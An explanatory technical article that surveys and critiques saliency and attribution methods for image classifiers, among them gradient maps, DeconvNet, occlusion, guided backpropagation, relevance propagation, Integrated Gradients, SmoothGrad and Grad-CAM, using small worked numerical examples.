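If a pixel's gradient is −0.9 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.1 for blue, its value in the map for one crop is 0.9, the largest absolute value of the three. The map doesn't show that more red would lower the score, or that the value came from red. The final map averages the maps from ten crops, so it is not the gradient at any one of them. Because the averaging uses absolute values, positive and negative gradients from different crops cannot cancel out.

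### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues published maps for randomly selected photographs, which is better than choosing the most attractive ones. They also used the maps in their entry to the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program had to name the object in each image and draw a box around it.

A gradient map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the map as a starting point for a separate program, GraphCut, which divides a photograph by colour. The top 5% of pixels in the map supplied the typical colours of the object, and the bottom 30% supplied those of the background. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to one or the other. The largest connected piece of the object became the final outline, and the box was drawn around it. This was repeated for each of the network's five most probable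 classes.

Under a common criterion, stated in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021), a result is correct if the class is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. With five guesses per photograph, the gradient maps had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from boxes in the training data. The year before, Simonyan and colleagues' older method, which unlike the gradient maps did learn from boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

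Some of those errors were wrong classes, since the network's five guesses missed the right class in 17.7% of validation photographs. If the rate was similar in the contest, the box was wrong in about a third of the photographs for which the class was right. This accuracy is impressive for a network trained only with class labels, and it shows that gradients carry information about where objects are.

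It is less impressive beside a method that ignores the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, compared several ways of placing the box when the correct class is already known, so their figures are not comparable with the 46.4%:

| Source of the box | Localisation error |
| --- | --- |
| Whole image | 59.7% |
| Central rectangle covering half the image | 46.3% |
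| Gradient map | 41.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masks | 36.9% |

Many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the middle, so the central rectangle did nearly as well as the gradient map. Two of the other saliency methods in the comparison did worse than the rectangle.

Even a perfect score would not show that the network relied on the object. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a data set in which polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow, so a network could classify every bear correctly by detecting snow. As with the timestamped X-rays, a map that correctly highlighted the snow would fail the test, while one that outlined the bear would pass even though the network did not use the bear.

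GraphCut further weakens the link between the box and the network. If the brightest 5% of the map lies on a dog's face, the colour segmentation can extend the outline to the whole body, and the box then looks right even if the body had no effect on the score.

### DeconvNet reconstructions

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what units in the middle of a network respond to. Their method, DeconvNet, first runs a photograph forward through the network. It then keeps one activation in a chosen layer, sets the others in that layer to zero and works back towards the pixels. In each layer it goes through up to three operations:

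1. **Unpooling.** Some layers shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 1, 5, 2 and 0, only the 5 goes forward, and the program records where it was. On the way back, the value from the layer above goes to that position, and the rest of the block gets zeros.
2. **Rectification.** Negative values become zero.
3. **Filtering.** The program applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

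The reconstruction looks like a small piece of the original photograph because the recorded positions come from that photograph. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the unpooling and filtering steps are the same as in backpropagation, so the reconstruction differs from a gradient only in how it treats ReLUs.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus showed reconstructions from the nine strongest activations in the validation photographs, next to the matching pieces of those photographs. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses. One set of nine pieces in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background, a shared feature that a viewer with only the photographs might have missed.

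They also used the pictures to improve the network design that had won the 2012 contest. They saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Reconstructions from the second layer contained artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The share of validation photographs for which none of the network's five guesses was correct fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

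This is stronger evidence than a picture that looks right, because the diagnosis led to a measurable change. It only partly supports DeconvNet, since anyone can display first-layer filters directly. It also concerns a fault in the network's design, so we can't infer from it whether a reconstruction explains the classification of a particular photograph.

### Covering parts of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class and the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. An occlusion map plots the correct class's probability against the position of the square.

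"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" gives three examples of covering parts of a photograph with a grey square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog.

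Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and doesn't rely only on the surrounding scene. Their three example photographs support this but are too few to show how often it holds. They also argued that the experiment validates the reconstructions, because a feature map's activity fell when the square covered the structure shown in its reconstruction. This is evidence that the reconstructions show what activates a feature map. But the car and the dog show that even an accurate picture of the strongest feature map can be a poor guide to the classification, which depends on many feature maps.

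An occlusion map measures the actual change in the output, while a gradient gives only an estimate based on the slope. In the toy network from earlier, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient for b is −1, so the estimated effect of setting b to zero is a rise of 2 in the score. The actual rise is 2.5, from −1.7 to 0.8, because the third unit switches on as b falls. Occlusion takes more computing time, since each position of the square needs its own forward run.

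The measurement can still mislead. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one may change little, so both would look unimportant. Similarly, a small square may never hide enough of an object to affect the answer. And because Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, a drop in one class's probability could also come from a rise in another class's score.

Covering part of a photograph also adds something new to it. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a network might mistake a green patch for grass and therefore assign a higher probability to "giraffe". Blurring a region avoids adding a block of colour, but it removes little from smooth scenes such as seashores. They therefore switched at random between blur and noisy random colours when training their own masking method, so that the masks could not adapt to one kind of cover.

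## Guided backpropagation: clear pictures that partly recover the input

DeconvNet and the gradient differ only in how their backward passes treat ReLUs. In 2014 a group in Freiburg combined the two treatments into guided backpropagation, which gives much cleaner pictures than either. Later work found that these pictures hardly change with the class they are meant to explain, and that even an untrained network produces clear ones.

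### Three rules for a ReLU

When a backward pass reaches a ReLU, two numbers are available: the unit's input from the forward run and the signal arriving from the layer above. The methods differ in which of these has to be positive for the signal to pass. For four units, the results are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Arriving signal | −4 | 5 | 6 | −7 |
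| Gradient (forward input positive) | −4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet (signal positive) | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation (both positive) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and its negative signal means that raising its value would lower the output. The gradient keeps this signal, while the other two methods discard it. Unit 2 was inactive, but DeconvNet passes its signal.

Neither modified rule computes the true gradient, and the values they give can have the opposite sign. In the toy network from earlier, S = h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3, the gradient at a = 0.1 and b = 2 was (3, −1). Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal to h2 and gives (3, 1), so b gets a positive value although raising b lowers the score. DeconvNet blocks that signal too, but lets the signal of 5 through the inactive unit h3 and gives (8, −4).

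### Why the Freiburg group changed the rule

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built an image network without max-pooling, the step that keeps the largest value in each block. DeconvNet uses the recorded positions of those values. Without them, it still showed simple patterns for the three lowest layers but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that units in higher layers respond to many different images, so no single pattern can represent them and a reconstruction has to use information from the input image. Guided backpropagation does this by adding the gradient's condition, that the forward input to a unit was positive, to DeconvNet's rule.

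Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on the reasoning that they belong to units that reduce the activation being visualised. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) still uses this reasoning. It applies guided backpropagation to a network that classifies heart recordings, and describes the method as focusing on features with a positive influence. The reasoning holds for a single layer, but not for several. If unit A suppresses unit B, and B counts against the class, then A supports the class. The rule blocks the signal at B, so it leaves out A's support through that path.

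To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training, which gave DeconvNet the recorded positions it needs. They also tested a network that had max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures in both networks. They judged this by eye, from a few photographs.

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the sharpness of the pictures to compare networks. They applied guided backpropagation to four ImageNet networks, with error rates from 41.8% to 23.4%, and observed on two photographs that the networks with lower error produced more sharply focused features. They called this a very good example of how visualisation helps people understand the performance of different designs. But the networks differed in design as well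 as accuracy, and design alone can affect sharpness.

### How an untrained network reproduces its input

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the sharpness without assuming that the network has learned anything. It starts with a network of three layers: the image, a convolutional layer with ReLUs, and the class scores. Every weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero.

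For a filter-sized patch y of the image and a class k, guided backpropagation computes

Σᵢ max(Vᵢₖ, 0) × wᵢ × [wᵢ·y > 0]

where wᵢ is the i-th filter, Vᵢₖ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score, and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The argument has three steps:

1. **The forward ReLU selects filters.** The bracket keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch. Since the filters are random, their sideways parts cancel on average, and what remains points in the direction of the patch.
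2. **The backward ReLU stops these filters from cancelling.** With guided backpropagation no filter gets a negative weight, so the sum approaches a positive multiple of the patch. In the gradient, about half of the weights are negative, and the sum averages out to zero and leaves noise.
3. **The patches go back to their places.** Together they approximately form the original image. The class enters only through the weights Vᵢₖ, and the positive ones have the same average for every class, so with enough filters the class makes no difference.

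A patch of two pixels can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose it points north, and eight filters of equal length point in the main compass directions. Only the north, north-east and north-west filters are active. Any sum of these with positive weights points within 45 degrees of north, and their unweighted sum points exactly north. If their weights are −1, 2 and −1 respectively, as they could be in a gradient, the sum points almost due east.

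The proof also assumes that all patches have the same overall magnitude. The formula that Nie and colleagues derive divides each patch by its magnitude, so faint texture would come out stronger than it is in the photograph.

DeconvNet uses the same formula without the bracket. The filters then average to zero, so in this simple network its picture is noise, like the gradient map. Adding max-pooling changes that because it mostly selects units with positive responses, so the recorded positions have much the same effect as the bracket. The selection is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

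Small filters matter because the number of filters needed for a clear picture grows with the number of values each filter covers. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image covers 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand such filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image covers 150,528 values. In their experiments, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while 4,096 fully connected units gave noise. Even when they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

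The result also holds for deeper networks. In an untrained copy of VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

This casts doubt on the comparison by Grün and colleagues. Their least accurate network, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, has first-layer filters that cover 11 by 11 pixels, while those of VGG-16 cover 3 by 3. The sharper pictures may come partly from smaller filters, and repeating the comparison with untrained copies would help separate the two explanations.

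### Trained networks and the choice of class

The argument is less rigorous for trained weights, which are not random draws. Many first-layer filters of a trained network detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few units and tends to disappear from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches, often from the background. Training therefore determines which part of the image guided backpropagation recovers.

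Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is the same for every class. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a fully connected layer, and they claim that every unit in that layer sends back almost the same picture. If so, any mixture of these pictures with positive weights is that picture again, whichever class the backward pass starts from. Their evidence for the claim is that two randomly chosen units have weights with very similar histograms. This is weak, because a histogram shows how often each weight occurs and not which inputs it connects to. The case for trained networks rests mainly on four experiments:

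- **Two classes, one photograph.** For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two class scores at random and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the trained and the untrained VGG-16.
- **A changed prediction.** They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.
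- **Partly trained networks.** They loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later ones random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Once the convolutional layers were in place, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained.
- **An edge detector.** Subtracting from each pixel its neighbour on the left gives a picture very similar to guided backpropagation, except that guided backpropagation also removes some of the background.

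The experiment with two classes is the most direct evidence that the maps cannot explain a choice between classes. However, a map that changes with the class is not necessarily a good explanation, because gradient maps changed even in the untrained network, where by the theory they are noise. Similarly, the panda result supports gradient maps only if they changed because the prediction did, and they might instead have changed because gradients are unstable.

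In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the trained convolutional layers clearly affect the picture that guided backpropagation produces. The picture therefore contains information about the network, but very little about why one class scored higher than another. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists high resolution as the main strength of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, and warns that neither reliably highlights the right object in photographs containing several classes.

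### When the starting class stops mattering

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) identified a different cause of the same problem in methods that pass back a custom relevance score instead of the gradient. One widely used rule, the z⁺-rule, divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has relevance 10 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0.

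Each layer then acts as a matrix without negative entries. Its entries depend on the photograph and the weights, but not on the class. To get the map, the program starts with a vector that selects the class and multiplies it by each matrix in turn.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose that every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that the classes "cat" and "dog" start from (1, 0) and (0, 1):

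| | Start | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cat" | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (14, 13) |
| "Dog" | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) | (13, 14) |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.8 | 0.976 | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors for the two classes start at right angles, but after three layers their maps are almost proportional. Rescaling the maps for display removes any constant factor between them, so they look nearly the same.

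The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns that are non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside that cone. Under the conditions of the theorem, the cone shrinks to a line. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit, and excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so how close their matrix products come to rank one has to be measured.

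Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺-rule on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.00037. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images, using SSIM, which measures the similarity of two images patch by patch. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

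Another test used random starting vectors in place of the class and measured how quickly they aligned as they were propagated backward through the network. Even in a six-layer network, their median cosine similarity under the z⁺-rule exceeded 0.999999.

This is stronger evidence than a few similar-looking pictures, because it combines a proof with a measurement of the predicted effect. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image collections usually have one object per photograph. A map that outlines the only object looks right even if the map for any other class would outline it too. They also note that the modified methods tend to highlight contours, although earlier research had found that ImageNet networks rely more on texture. For example, those networks classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

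### Which methods escape

The theorem applies directly to methods that use the z⁺-rule: Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Other versions of LRP also pass back negative relevance but give it less weight. The most common of these still converged in the experiments. A version with much larger weights converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

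Sixt and colleagues do not cover guided backpropagation in their analysis, because the method applies a ReLU to the backward signal. This makes the backward pass non-linear, so no fixed matrix can describe it. They refer to the theory of Nie and colleagues to explain why the method fails.

The gradient avoids this because its matrices contain negative entries, which allow different starting vectors to keep different directions but do not guarantee it. For instance, if each layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) after three layers and are still at right angles. Methods that average gradients or multiply them by the input also avoid the problem, as do methods that only alter the input, such as occlusion.

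DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline input, was the only method with a modified relevance rule that did not converge. It handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well.

Some partial remedies use a different rule for the last layers or subtract the map for all other classes. They make the maps more sensitive to the class, but the earlier layers still converge. With one such combination on VGG-16, changing the class could brighten or darken whole areas of the map but could not bring out different details within them.

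A method can avoid convergence and still produce maps that do not distinguish between classes. *CASE* (2025) examined Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional feature maps and their gradients, and several of its variants. Many of these methods gave nearly identical maps for different classes, even though they do not use the z⁺-rule.

A modified backward pass can still depend on the class. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces the ReLU's all-or-nothing gate with a fraction that rises smoothly with the forward input, and keeps negative signals. In a simple version of this rule, the four units in the first table would pass back about −3.9, 0.8, 6.0 and −0.2. Moving photographs without ostriches a few steps in the resulting direction for "ostrich" added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks, which a signal that didn't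 depend on the class could not have done. The smooth gate also did better than ordinary gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures such as faithfulness and stability.

### Input information instead of scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that critics have misread these maps. They take a map from guided backpropagation or the z⁺-rule to represent the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. If they are right, the map would naturally resemble the photograph.

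Their theory covers rules that delete some terms from the backward pass so that the signal agrees better with the layer's activations. Agreement, or alignment, here means cosine similarity. They show that guided backpropagation, the z⁺-rule and a third method, RectGrad, all work this way, and they prove two results:

- In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, such rules approximately recover the input. The weights need not follow a bell curve, as long as they favour no direction.
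- If the signal arriving at a layer already matches that layer's activations, the next step back is at least as well aligned with the layer's input as it would be with a random signal. The proof requires weight vectors of equal length at right angles to each other.

Alignment therefore builds up from layer to layer. On VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a modified one in more and more layers, starting at the output. As they did so, the final map became steadily more similar to the photograph. The effect was stronger with random weights than with trained weights, which fit the conditions less well.

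They present the theory as better than its predecessors, but the evidence for this is mixed. The theory explains guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule together, which neither earlier theory could. They also found that random weights spread evenly around a ring worked as well as weights from a bell curve, and they treat this as evidence against Nie and colleagues, whose proof assumes a bell curve. But that proof doesn't cover other weights, so the finding extends the earlier result without contradicting it.

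They argue against Sixt and colleagues by showing that maps lose much of their content when most of the upper-layer weights are set to zero, although random weights there leave the maps largely intact. Zeroing so many weights could easily create the zero columns or right angles that the theorem excludes, so this is not a clear counterexample either.

The new reading suggests testing a map by giving it back to the network as an input. Zheng and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified a photograph correctly more often when the map produced much the same decision as the photograph than when the decision changed considerably. They also tested networks that an attacker had trained to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the image. The maps highlighted the trigger,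 and for two of the four kinds of attack, the map alone reproduced the decision.

These results make it reasonable to use the maps to see what image content survives the network's filtering. Zheng and colleagues also say their theory explains why removing the highlighted pixels often changes the prediction. But "used in the decision" is ambiguous. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the map highlights both animals regardless of which class it is meant to explain, it may correctly show that both activated the network, but it does not show why the network chose "cat". None of Zheng and colleagues' experiments changes the class to be explained, so the main objection remains unanswered.

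The maps can also omit information the network used. Suppose a score is ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(c), with a = 1 and c = 3. The input c lowers the score from 1 to −5 and may decide the answer, but guided backpropagation assigns it zero because the signal passed back to its ReLU is negative.

If the map shows the information a network uses, then an untrained network with random weights uses nearly the whole photograph. That may be true, but then a clear, detailed picture is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Sarpong and Commey conclude that if a map changes little when a network's weights change, it cannot by itself support strong claims about how that particular network reasons.

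The lost information may still be present in the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the pass as a distribution over paths through the network and compares these distributions directly. For the LRP rules it covers, randomising the weights changed the paths almost completely, while the maps kept some of their structure. Adding up all the paths that end at the same pixel removes the difference between them, and the paper acknowledges that the maps still fail.

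## From gradient to picture: products, averages and colour scales

Researchers rarely display a plain gradient. They multiply it by the image, average it over many inputs or take it from a layer inside the network, and software then turns the resulting numbers into colours. A network with only three inputs is enough to show how much these choices can change the picture. Its inputs are the pixels p, q and r, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its score is

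S = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2p) − 2q + r

In the image to be explained, p is white, q is black and r is mid-grey (0.5). The score is 1.5, and the gradient is 0 for p, −2 for q and 1 for r.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The gradient for p is zero, yet turning p black would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.5. The score stops rising once p reaches 0.5, so a slight change at p = 1 has no effect. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the score S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave x blank, although x is the only input.

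Image networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes photographs that fade in from black while the Inception V4 network classifies them. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes, so the gradient at the finished photograph can miss much of what raised the score.

Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ for input i, measures contribution instead of sensitivity, but it doesn't solve this problem, since an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still scores 0. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that one common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

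Integrated Gradients collects the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with one input and a baseline of 0, the path is x = 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1, which equals the rise in the score.

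The attributions from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Five steps at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give a total of 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise developers to check the total.

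Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify integrated gradients by its mathematical properties because they could find no experiment that separates a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering images. They also prove that the straight path from the baseline to the input is the only one that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

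Other rules for dividing credit are still defensible. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, a = 1 and b = 3, and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to a, while Shapley values give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path with one that brings in the least important pixels first. In its picture of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the object.

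### Black, white and other baselines

For the image with three pixels, the methods give these values:

| Pixel | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Integrated Gradients, white baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p (white) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q (black) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| r (grey) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the three pixels ranks first in at least one column. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for q, so q's attribution is zero. The same happens to p with a white baseline.

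Completeness can't show which baseline is better, since both columns add up to 1.5. Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknowns as features, but only a single prediction to determine them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. Here the all-black and all-white images both score exactly zero, and neither shows an object. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black to random noise partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, but a cleaner picture isn't evidence about the network.

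*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map with a black baseline that leaves out the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. In its medical example, blood sugar gets no importance when both the patient's level and the baseline are zero, although that level would be fatal.

The article considers several alternative baselines, each with its own bias. A baseline that moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value has no blind spot for any colour, but it contains a lot of information about the image. A blurred copy of the image favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise may match some pixels by chance, so its results need averaging over many draws. The expected gradients method averages over baselines drawn from the training images.

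Averaging can move the blind spot instead of removing it. The average of the black and white columns is 0.5 for p, 1 for q and 0 for r. The grey pixel, r, now gets 0 because its brightness is halfway between the two baselines, even though its gradient is 1 everywhere.

When a deletion test is used to choose a baseline, the result depends partly on whether the test and the attribution method define a "missing" pixel in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 images. Training images and uniform noise did well, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

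Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. Avoiding a zero baseline is reasonable for objects with black parts, but the recommended alternatives replace one bias with another. They argue more convincingly that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

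Gradient times input also uses a baseline of zero, and the colour that zero represents depends on how the software encodes images. Suppose a program rescales brightness to run from −1 to 1 and adjusts the network so that every image keeps its score. Black is now −1, mid-grey is 0, and each slope is half as large. The products become 0 for p, 1 for q and 0 for r, so the black pixel, q, now receives all the importance, whereas before it received none.

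### SmoothGrad and judging by eye

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, address a different problem, the speckled look of gradient maps. They moved from a photograph to a copy that people can't tell apart from it, in tiny steps, and plotted the gradient of one pixel along the way. It swung widely although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They therefore add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

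SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh set of noise values with standard deviation σ. The result approximates the gradient of a different function, the average score over noisy copies of the image. Averaging does little to correct saturation. With σ = 0.2, noise moves p below 0.5 in only 0.6% of the copies, so the average gradient with respect to p rises from 0 to only about 0.01.

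The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. In half the copies, p becomes brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such values, and puts their share at about 12.6%.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If a pixel's gradients in four noisy copies are 5, −4, 6 and −5, their average is 0.5, but the average of their absolute values is 5. The formula averages signed gradients, so this pixel would nearly disappear. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values before averaging their ten crops, and that order would keep the pixel bright.

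Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level by looking at the maps. They found that a σ of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel balanced sharpness against the structure of the original image, though the best value varied between images. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They then inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad more visually coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They call a map coherent if its highlights fall on the object and not the background.

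*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* evaluates its maps by visual inspection because, as it acknowledges, no correct maps exist to compare them with. It also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in a gradient map might be central to the network's decision. The inspection is good evidence that SmoothGrad makes clearer pictures, but not that the pictures are more faithful, because the network may rely on the background.

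*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that this criterion can fail badly. A network learned to classify handwritten digits from images in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit. It was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. The expected gradients method highlighted the corner, but a blurred edge detector, which doesn't use the network, looked like the better explanation because it outlined the digit. From 2018, researchers also tested attribution methods on networks with random weights.

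### Grad-CAM's layer and its enlargement

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) set out to fix another fault, that pictures from guided backpropagation hardly change with the class. An earlier method, CAM, produced maps specific to a class, but only for networks with a particular final stage. Grad-CAM works on many more designs without retraining. It stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last, and computes one weight for each feature map Aₖ:

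wₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ)

Averaging the gradients discards information about position. Suppose a feature map has four cells with activations 3, 3, 0 and 0 and gradients 4, −2, 0 and 0. Multiplying by the average gradient, 0.5, gives both active cells 1.5, although raising the second cell's activation would lower the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives 12 and −6. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging is especially harmful for small targets such as lesions, because it dilutes a strong local gradient with the background.

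The final ReLU removes areas that count against the class. Without it, the error in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking absolute values of the gradients, which lowered the error to 58.2% but made the maps look slightly worse. They note that most of these photographs contain only one class, so the error rate can't fully measure how well a map separates classes.

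Users must also choose the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the best-looking maps usually came from the deepest convolutional layer, and that shallower layers located the object less well. The deepest layer is also the coarsest. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 cells, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

Software enlarges the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the image by interpolation. Between neighbouring cells with values 0 and 1, a pixel a quarter of the way across gets 0.25. The soft edge of a hot spot comes from this enlargement, so it doesn't show where the network's evidence ends. In Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, which adds details such as stripes and whiskers. However, guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image regardless of the class.

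Combining several layers can recover some real detail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how often a map's brightest point fell on the target. Combining layers raised this rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness by comparing their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but 0.254 is weak agreement, since identical rankings would give 1.

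### From numbers to brightness

Simonyan and colleagues combined the values for a pixel's three colour channels into one by taking the largest absolute value, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the absolute value of their sum. For a pixel with values of −0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, these rules give 0.9 and 0.4. For a pixel with 0.3 in every channel, they give 0.3 and 0.9, so the two rules rank the pixels in opposite orders.

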